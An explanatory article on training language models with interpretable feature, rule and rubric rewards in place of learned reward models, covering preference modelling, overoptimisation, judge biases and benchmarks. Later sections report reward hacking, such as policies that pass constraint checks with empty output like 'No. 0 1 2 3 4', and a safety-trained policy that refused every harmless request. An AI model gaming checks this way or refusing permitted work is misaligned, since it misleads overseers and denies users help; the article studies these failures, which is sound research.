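# Aligning Language Models with Interpretable Features Instead of Learned Reward Models

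## What is a feature-based reward, and what does it replace?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers then train it to answer requests usefully and refuse dangerous ones, mostly by using a reward, which is a number that rates each response. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In the standard method, the reward comes from a learned reward model, a second neural network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. This network gives each response a single score and does not explain it. A feature-based reward replaces that score with a weighted sum of named properties of the response, such as relevance, harmfulness or length, and a designer can read and change each weight.

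### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued for learning the reward from people's feedback instead of writing it down. A task like answering emails has no built-in score, as an Atari game does, and the person who wants the emails answered has only an implicit grasp of what a good answer is, though they can usually recognise one. The learned reward specifies *what* to achieve, while *how* to achieve it is left to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. Leike and colleagues counted it an advantage that anyone who understands the reward also knows what the system is optimising. That advantage depends on having a reward somebody can understand, and a neural network's score is hard to understand.

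OpenAI applied the idea to a general assistant, InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model to predict which response in a pair the contractors preferred. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

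What turns pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Only differences between scores enter the formula.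 Add five to every score for a prompt and nothing changes, so a lone score of 3.1 carries no information.

The pairs are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their reward models picked the preferred response with 72% accuracy for contractors whose choices were in the training data and 70% for the other contractors.

The reinforcement-learning step looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

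$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drifting is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is important because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it was trained on. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

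Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also drops the reference policy. Its reward is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens (word fragments) of a response, and its loss trains the policy to give the preferred response a higher reward than the rejected one by a set margin. Learned scorers are often still used to build the preference pairs, though. In one of their setups, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with an existing network, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the pair.

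Best-of-N selection draws N responses from the policy, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring, without changing the policy's parameters. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, classifies it as a use of rewards at inference time. A developer can also use the selected responses as training data to fine-tune the policy.

All of these methods learn what people chose but not why. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, point out that a preference judgement combines many considerations into one verdict, so a developer can't easily tell which of them the reward will favour, and changing the priorities generally requires new judgements. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), single-score reward models dominate two of the main reward-model benchmarks, but their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias.

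### Adding up named features

A feature-based reward, in its most common form, is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(x,y).$$

Each $f_k$ measures one named feature of the response, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight. For example, a reward might score two responses to the same prompt on three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of +1 for helpfulness, −2 for harm and +0.2 for length.

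| Response | Helpfulness (+1) | Harm (−2) | Length (+0.2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 adds 0.90 | 0.3 takes 0.60 | 0.5 adds 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 adds 0.60 | 0 takes nothing | 0.2 adds 0.04 | 0.64 |

B wins because A, though more helpful, loses 0.60 for its harm, as the table shows. Halving the harm weight to −1 raises A to 0.70 and leaves B at 0.64, which reverses the order. The two responses tie at a harm weight of −1.2, which a designer can calculate before training anything. A learned reward model would give only the two totals, 0.40 and 0.64, so a developer who found it too cautious would have no separate harm weight to reduce.

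Methods that share this formula still differ in who names the features, what measures them and who sets the weights.

Researchers can choose the features themselves. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, picked length, repetition and relevance because earlier studies had tied surface properties like length to human preferences. Gaebler and colleagues used a language model to break down Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Other methods find features in preference data or in an existing reward model, then name them.

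Some features only require counting. Kim and Seo's length feature is the number of words divided by 100, and their repetition feature is the share of three-word sequences that occur only once. Relevance is harder to count, so they used a small retrieval network that compares the prompt with the response. Most recent systems use a judge, a language model that scores the response against a written criterion; a weighted list of such criteria is a rubric. A judge limits how readable the reward is, because anyone can read the sum but each number in it comes from another neural network. Some properties, such as sycophancy, don't show in a single response, so Gaebler and colleagues have the judge compare the response with new ones to the same prompt with the user's stated opinion removed.

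Features can describe the text or the policy's internal activations while it reads or writes. For example, a sparse autoencoder represents those activations using a few entries from a large dictionary.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to choose the weights. Designers set them by hand, fit them to preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria, or let them adapt during training. One common rule, given in *RAR^2* (2026), divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights, so that a prompt with twelve criteria and a prompt with three yield comparable rewards. Negative weights lower the sum but are not counted in the divisor.

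Adding the features together is also a choice. Kim and Seo multiply theirs instead, and found that this worked better. With a product, a long response can't make up for having no relevance, as it could with a sum, because zero relevance makes the whole reward zero.

A criterion's influence on the reward also depends on its gain, which Fan and colleagues define as the gap between the average score the judge gives to responses that meet the criterion and the average it gives to those that don't. The influence is the weight times this gain. Suppose that for helpfulness, a judge gives helpful responses 0.9 on average and unhelpful ones 0.1, but for harm, it gives harmful responses 0.6 and harmless ones 0.4. With the weights from the example, helpfulness moves the reward by 0.8 and harm by only 0.4, although the harm weight is twice as large.

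Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, but this correction made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. So a designer who wants to know what a weight does has to look at the judge's scores too.

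### When the score stops tracking quality

Any reward a developer can compute is a stand-in for the quality people want. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while that quality stalls or falls. Overoptimisation is the same failure viewed as a matter of degree, since optimising against an imperfect reward improves quality up to a point and then reduces it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how optimising against a learned reward model affects true quality. It used models of the GPT-3 generation, so its numbers are dated, but researchers still copy its design. Checking true quality at every stage of training would take a great many human labels, so the researchers instead used scores from a stronger reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the measure of true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000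 pairs of responses. The researchers fitted smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They fitted the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

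$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ captures the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss (this $\beta$ is not the one in the KL penalty). For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. Best-of-N moves a policy slowly because its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

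Noise explains part of the pattern. If the proxy score equals true quality plus random error, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for errors that raise the score, so true quality improves less than the proxy score does. But if the noise were simple, it would only slow the rise in the gold score. The gold score fell, so either the noise was more complicated or the proxies failed in some other way at high scores.

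Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. Raising $K$ above $\log M$ adds no further gain and makes overoptimisation more likely.

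That law covers rewards fitted to comparisons. A hand-written formula has no $M$, and its errors come from whatever its features leave out. The gold-model test works equally well on such a formula, and Kim and Seo used it on theirs. The test's weakness is that the gold model is also a learned reward model, so the test only measures agreement with another network's scores.

### Measuring helpfulness

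A trained policy is usually evaluated by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a baseline's. At 50%, the judge prefers each equally often. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 on 85% of prompts. Language models now do most of this judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early test of the practice, found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

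The same study found that the judges could be swayed by the order and length of the answers. When shown two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Zheng and colleagues recommend asking twice with the order swapped, counting a win only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise calling a tie. They also padded answers by restating a list without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time.

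Answer length can distort a whole leaderboard. AlpacaEval compares each policy with a GPT-4 Turbo baseline on 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo also as the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that prompting the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate from 50% to 22.9%, while prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. The paper corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then setting the length term to zero. After the correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is important for feature-based rewards because putting a positive weight on length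 will raise the uncorrected win rate under a judge that favors long answers, whether or not the answers improve.

Newer judges are better, but two studies disagree on how much. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them. The worst favoured one position in about 69% of verdicts, while the best showed almost no position bias, and the correlation between extra length and winning stayed below 0.011 for every judge. They also caution against relying on raw agreement, because their best judge on the MT-Bench questions matched human verdicts 85% of the time but scored only 0.51 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five somewhat older judges and found negligible position bias in all of them, but a strong preference for longer answers in three.

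Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no length bias in Norman and colleagues' study but a large one in Soumik's, most likely because the studies used different kinds of answer pairs. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, in which length varies along with everything else. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, and a fair judge would have rated the two equally. If training has pushed a policy towards longer answers, its outputs will be closer to Soumik's pairs, so his result is more worrying for anyone comparing rewards.

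The largest bias Soumik found was toward formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 such pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Dubois and colleagues' regression could include a term for formatting, but the correction they published for AlpacaEval adjusts only for length.

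## Can a hand-written formula stand in for a learned reward model?

In the simplest feature-based reward, the designer chooses both the features and the formula that combines them. Kim and Seo tried this in 2024 with little more than length, repetition and relevance, and the resulting policies did about as well on chat benchmarks as policies trained against some open reward models of the time. In later attempts, formulas that measure how well a response answers its prompt have sometimes matched learned reward models, while formulas that only count surface properties have made policies worse.

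### The formula

The features in Kim and Seo's formula include length in hundreds of words ($L$), non-repetition ($P$), and query relevance ($Q$). $P$ is 1 for a response that never repeats a three-word sequence. The retrieval network Contriever turns the prompt and the response into vectors, and $Q$ is their dot product. A fourth feature, reference relevance ($A$), is computed the same way from the response and a reference answer in the training data.

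The reward depends on the type of question:

$$R = \begin{cases} L \cdot P \cdot Q & \text{if the question is open-ended,} \\ P \cdot F(A) & \text{if it is closed-ended.} \end{cases}$$

$F$ scales up reference relevance to the range of the length feature, so that both types of question receive similar rewards. GPT-4 classified the questions as open-ended, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", or closed-ended, such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" The researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand and agreed with about 83%.

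Suppose a policy gives two answers to the film question, a 20-word sentence and a 300-word history of the series. The scores below are invented, and $F$ multiplies by 4.

| Response | $L$ | $P$ | $Q$ | $A$ | Reward if open-ended | Reward if closed-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 3.60 |
| 300-word history | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.60 |

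The short answer gets more than twice the reward of the long one if GPT-4 labels the question correctly, but the long answer gets ten times the reward if GPT-4 mislabels the question as open-ended. On open-ended questions, doubling the length raises the reward unless it cuts the product of the other two features by half or more. The open-ended rule doesn't measure whether the response is true.

### Training against it

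Kim and Seo fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on example answers, then trained it with the formula as the reward for up to 5,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with their gold model, a 34-billion-parameter reward model called *Starling-RM-34B*. They counted a formula as a success if the gold score kept rising along with the formula's own score.

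Length alone failed this test because the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, while the length reward kept climbing. Singhal and colleagues had earlier reported good results from rewarding length, but they trained for at most 400 steps, probably too few to see the decline. Query relevance alone failed in much the same way as length. Multiplying length by non-repetition made the fall in the gold score much smaller, and including query relevance as well prevented it. The gold score rose most steadily when the formula also included the branch for closed-ended questions.

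The rank correlation between the formula's score and the gold score rose from −0.66 for length alone to 0.05, 0.86 and then 0.99 as the researchers added each part. Each run had only about ten checkpoints, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.99 means little, but the change of sign is hard to attribute to chance. A second dataset, AlpacaFarm, gave similar correlations for length alone and for the full formula.

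A high correlation shows that the policy kept improving, but not by how much. To measure the size of the improvement, the researchers used three benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4, to compare policies trained with different rewards. Vicuna-Bench gives the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model on 80 questions, AlpacaEval gives the win rate against an older OpenAI model, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

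| Reward used in training | Vicuna-Bench | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 15.9 | 3.9 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 59.4 | 19.6 | 3.8 |
| OpenAssistant | 61.3 | 19.1 | 3.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 73.8 | 28.0 | 4.2 |
| Gold model | 79.4 | 29.1 | 4.3 |
| Length alone | 67.5 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| Full formula | 76.9 | 23.4 | 4.4 |

The full formula beat SteamSHP-XL and OpenAssistant, two weaker reward models, on every benchmark. Against UltraRM-13B, one of the best open reward models then available, it won on Vicuna-Bench and MT-Bench and lost on AlpacaEval. The Vicuna-Bench lead was only two or three questions out of 80. AlpacaEval deserves more weight because it has ten times as many prompts, and the formula produced about 60% of UltraRM's improvement there. These win rates are not corrected for length, and the policy trained with the formula wrote longer answers, averaging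 243 tokens compared with 213 for UltraRM's.

On AlpacaFarm the order reversed: the formula had an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.2%, compared with 34.1% for UltraRM and 44.0% for the gold model. Kim and Seo also tested these policies on 119 other language tasks from SuperNI, which scores answers by their word overlap with a reference. The starting model scored 34.9. Training against UltraRM lowered the score to 28.8 and training against the gold model lowered it to 17.3, but the full formula left it at 34.9. Removing the formula's branch for closed-ended questions lowered the score to 22.6, and rewarding length alone lowered it to 7.4.

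So the branch protected the policy's other skills, but it also gave the formula an advantage over the learned reward models, because it compared responses to closed-ended questions with a reference answer. The SuperNI result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of reference answers, and of knowing when to be brief, than for the value of writing a reward by hand.

Stronger starting models had less room to improve. Training with the formula raised the AlpacaEval scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna by 5 to 6 points. The gold score levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger.

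### Did it need preference data?

Kim and Seo present the formula as a baseline that needs no pairwise human feedback and no reward-model training. Running the formula requires neither, but they used a learned reward model to design it. They judged each version by the scores of the gold model, *Starling-RM-34B*, which had been trained on Nectar, a dataset based on GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 then judged the benchmarks, one of which used the same 805 prompts. In the main experiment, the starting model had also learned from preference data, because its example answers were the 161,000 responses that people had preferred in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons.

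Using a gold model to choose the formula probably didn't inflate the results much. Choosing among half a dozen formulas takes very little information from the gold model, far less than a network gets from being fitted to the 64,000 examples in UltraRM's main dataset. The formula also worked with other training prompts and starting models.

A designer who has no gold model faces a larger problem. In the length-only run, the reward rose from start to finish, so a designer watching only the reward would have called the run a success. Someone writing a formula for legal advice, for example, would still need trusted judgements of quality to decide which features to include and when to stop training.

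### What the result says about reward models and benchmarks

The formula trained a policy surprisingly well, given how bad it is at picking the better of two responses. On RewardBench, which tests this ability, the full formula was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for UltraRM and 85.1% for the gold model. The version without the branch scored 45.4%, worse than chance, yet training against it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 15.9% to 23.2%. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that researchers routinely evaluate reward models by this kind of accuracy, although its relationship to the trained policy's performance has been little studied.

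This is partly because RewardBench covers safety and reasoning, while Kim and Seo trained and tested for general helpfulness. Choosing the longer response was correct for 77.7% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs but only 32.0% of its hard chat pairs.

The benchmarks of the time also favoured length. The length-only policy won 67.5% of its Vicuna-Bench comparisons, more than the policies trained against SteamSHP-XL and OpenAssistant, even though more of its sentences were off-topic and its MT-Bench score had dropped. Real users also tend to prefer longer responses. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined about 900 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had compared, and found that always choosing the longer response matched the users' verdict 65.1% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model matched it 76.7% of the time, so length alone gave more than half of that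 model's improvement over random guessing.

A crude formula could compete with learned reward models in 2024 partly because the judges, and the preferences behind those models, strongly favored properties that are easy to compute. The learned rewards were also fairly easy to beat in places. In one example from Kim and Seo, the policy trained against UltraRM advises a language learner to use the "Method of Feigned Passivity", which involves pretending not to understand the language.

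### Comparing responses with reference answers

Much of the newer work replaces the single formula with a comparison between each response and a reference answer to the same prompt. Chang and colleagues used BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts how many of a response's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference and penalizes responses that are too short. They trained three models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks was 34.3 before training, 44.6 after training with BLEU and 45.9 with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. A random reward gave 35.3, so the gain came from BLEU. Two annotators, both of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the BLEU-trained model's answers at least as good as those of the model trained with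 the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with two similar measures. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began with an average quality rating of 3.59 out of 5. Training on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, lowered this to 3.37, and training on BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, lowered it to 3.49. Training on PrefBERT, a small scorer that the researchers had trained on 19,000 rated answers, raised it to 3.98.

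The disagreement probably comes more from the reference answers than from the choice of measure. Chang and colleagues started from models not yet trained to follow instructions and found that BERTScore worked about as well as BLEU. Li and colleagues started from models already trained to do so, and their references included Reddit answers and the output of an old OpenAI model. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate those references directly, its rating fell to 2.59. A reward for resembling a reference can't be expected to help a policy that already writes better than the reference. In translation, *TAT-R1* (2025) found that adding BLEU to a learned quality reward raised the BLEU score but lowered scores on measures of meaning.

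*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison more selective. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, listed each answer's key points and picked keywords for each point. Half of the reward measures how closely the keywords in a response match the reference's in order and number. The other half is a weighted sum of small Python checks on style, such as length and formatting, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote.

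Qwen2.5-3B trained with this reward averaged 31.1 across five benchmarks, compared with 28.8 with a learned reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench, and 23.8 with BLEU. The reward also beat the learned model by 0.8 to 3.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, depending on the starting model, so longer answers don't explain the advantage. BLEU may have done worse here than in the earlier study because Jiang and colleagues trained on random prompts, whereas Chang and colleagues selected the prompts on which BLEU works best.

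The details of the keyword matching mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the policy padded its answers to include more of them, and its average score fell to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no keyword reward. The formula is also no longer written by hand. GPT-4o-mini writes a separate one for every prompt, including the weights, so whatever preferences shaped that model also shape the reward.

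### Checking only the constraints

Other recent rewards check only whether a response obeys explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with such a reward. The model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of these constraints, rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One over-trained policy, given a problem about a flower shop's profits with a minimum length and required keywords, repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and never addressed the problem.

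Adding a bonus to the reward when a learned reward model also rated the response highly brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but IFEval accuracy dropped to 86.1%. *VerIF* (2025) combined code checks with a language model that verifies the constraints code can't check. Removing the language model cut the score on CFBench, a broader test of instruction following, from 72 to 59, while removing the code checks instead gave a score of 73.

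This problem persists in stronger models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five model configurations on constraint checks. On average, the share of prompts with all constraints met rose from 27% to 45%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. They found similar behaviour in a released frontier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they took a question it could answer well and added the condition that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check.

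Their fix serves the same purpose as Kim and Seo's query relevance, and it needs no learned reward model. They measure how probable the starting policy would find the response if the prompt contained only the request, without its constraints. An answer that ignores the request scores low. When they rewarded this probability directly, the policy learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues therefore give a small bonus only when the probability falls between those of two answers from the starting policy, one written with the constraints and one without, and give no reward at all above that range. With this change, average quality stayed at 4.59, but the share of prompts with all constraints met rose to only 35%, a gain less than half as large as the original one.

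## Do rules, checklists and rubrics train models as helpful as preference data does?

Code can count words and find keywords, but it can't tell whether an answer about a flower shop's profits makes sense. A language model can, within limits, so developers now write a rubric describing what a good response should do and have a language model check each response against it. Models trained this way have followed detailed instructions better and refused fewer harmless requests than models trained with learned reward models. In general chat, a leading learned reward model still did better in 2025. Rubric methods overtook it in 2026, after researchers began using preference data to train the models that write and apply the criteria.

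### From written criteria to a reward

In the simplest design, the judge gets a separate prompt for each criterion, containing the user's request, the policy's response and the criterion, and answers yes or no. A short program then multiplies each verdict by the criterion's weight and adds up the results.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example from medicine. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications. A language model turned this reference answer into seven criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.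 A response earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding it.

Suppose a policy writes two answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends giving all 780 mEq. Answer B says only to give about 150 mEq, because a rapid full correction is risky. The verdicts below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
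| Explains why to correct only partially | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Sum of weights earned | 5.3 possible | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Answer A gets the higher reward although it recommends about five times the right dose, because the credit for its arithmetic offsets its wrong conclusion. A designer could reverse the order by raising the weight on the dose above 1.1. A stricter judge could also reverse it by failing Answer A on the calculation criterion, whose original wording requires the steps "before noting the adjusted dose for safety". Answer A never adjusts the dose, and failing that criterion would lower its reward to 0.38.

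### Rules for refusing and complying

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used written criteria to control when and how a model refuses, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Human comparisons had worked badly for this because annotators fell back on their own preferences when their instructions left room for interpretation. Some, for example, favoured responses to self-harm messages that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Correcting a mistake like that meant collecting new labels.

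The researchers started from a policy under which the model should refuse some requests briefly, decline others with more care, as when a user talks about self-harm, and comply with the rest. They broke the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user". Rules then rank combinations of these propositions. When the model should refuse a request, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above compliance.

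Mu and colleagues noticed that language models are more accurate when they answer one specific question than when they rate a response against a whole policy. Their judge answers "yes" or "no" to each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the feature. To tune the judge's prompts, they labelled 518 responses by hand. The largest judge then agreed with their labels 94% of the time, while one built with about 0.5% as much computing power agreed 75% of the time.

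The features don't make up the whole reward. The researchers add them to the score $R_{\text{rm}}$ of a learned reward model, which they had trained on human comparisons of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the response and $\phi_i$ is a feature. Each kind of request has its own set of about 20 features.

Nobody sets the weights $w_i$ directly. For each of 6,700 prompts, a model wrote one ideal response, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content, and the rules put the four in order. For every pair in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$, the fitting procedure minimises

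$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big),$$

which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least one point. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per kind of request are enough. Because the loss uses the total reward, each weight also depends on what the learned reward model already favours. A small weight on judgmental language might only mean that the reward model disliked it anyway.

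Mu and colleagues also tried setting weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content. In a mid-sized policy, this improved safety slightly but caused more needless refusals. The policy answered 88% to 90% of harmless requests, depending on the scale of the weights, compared with 94% with fitted weights.

Their main baseline is a reward model trained on the same helpfulness comparisons plus human comparisons about safety. The first two columns of the table show ratings by members of the research team, who didn't know which model had written each response. The last column shows results from Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, on 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

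| Reward used in training | Safe responses (people) | Harmless requests answered (people) | Safe responses (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Learned, with human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Learned helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Training with the rules removed most of the needless refusals, but Llama Guard counted about four times as many unsafe responses as with the human data. Mu and colleagues summarise the human ratings with an F1 score, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. The model trained with the rules scores 97.1, the one with human safety data 91.7, and the one with no safety data 95.8. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human data.

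The first baseline policy, trained on the human safety data, refused every harmless request in the test set because people had preferred a helpful answer to a refusal in too few of the comparisons. The researchers repaired the data by hand, and perhaps a better-balanced dataset would have closed more of the gap. But they discovered the problem only after a full training run, whereas with rules a needless refusal loses reward as soon as the policy produces one. When they added the rules to the reward model trained on the repaired data, the share of harmless requests that a mid-sized policy answered rose from 75% to 92%.

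None of this measures whether the answers became more helpful. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same, but the researchers reported no win rates, and the learned reward model still supplied most of the guidance on ordinary requests. The researchers expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

### A checklist for each instruction

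One set of propositions can cover refusals because they are much alike, but other responses can differ as much as a poem and a tax summary. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore generated a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots.

A model that is simply asked for a checklist may just repeat the instruction in other words. In the paper's preferred method, four small models first answer the instruction, with varying success. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then uses their answers to list the ways a response could fail. It writes each one as a yes/no question and rates its importance from 0 to 100. Policies trained on these checklists met all the constraints in 75.3% of cases on the FollowBench benchmark, compared with 72.8% for policies trained on checklists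 from the simpler method.

The same large model, acting as the judge, scores a response on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a question is about something exact, such as whether a word appears, the model also writes a small program to check it. The researchers average the program's result, either 0 or 100, with the judge's score. The response's total is the weighted average over all the questions.

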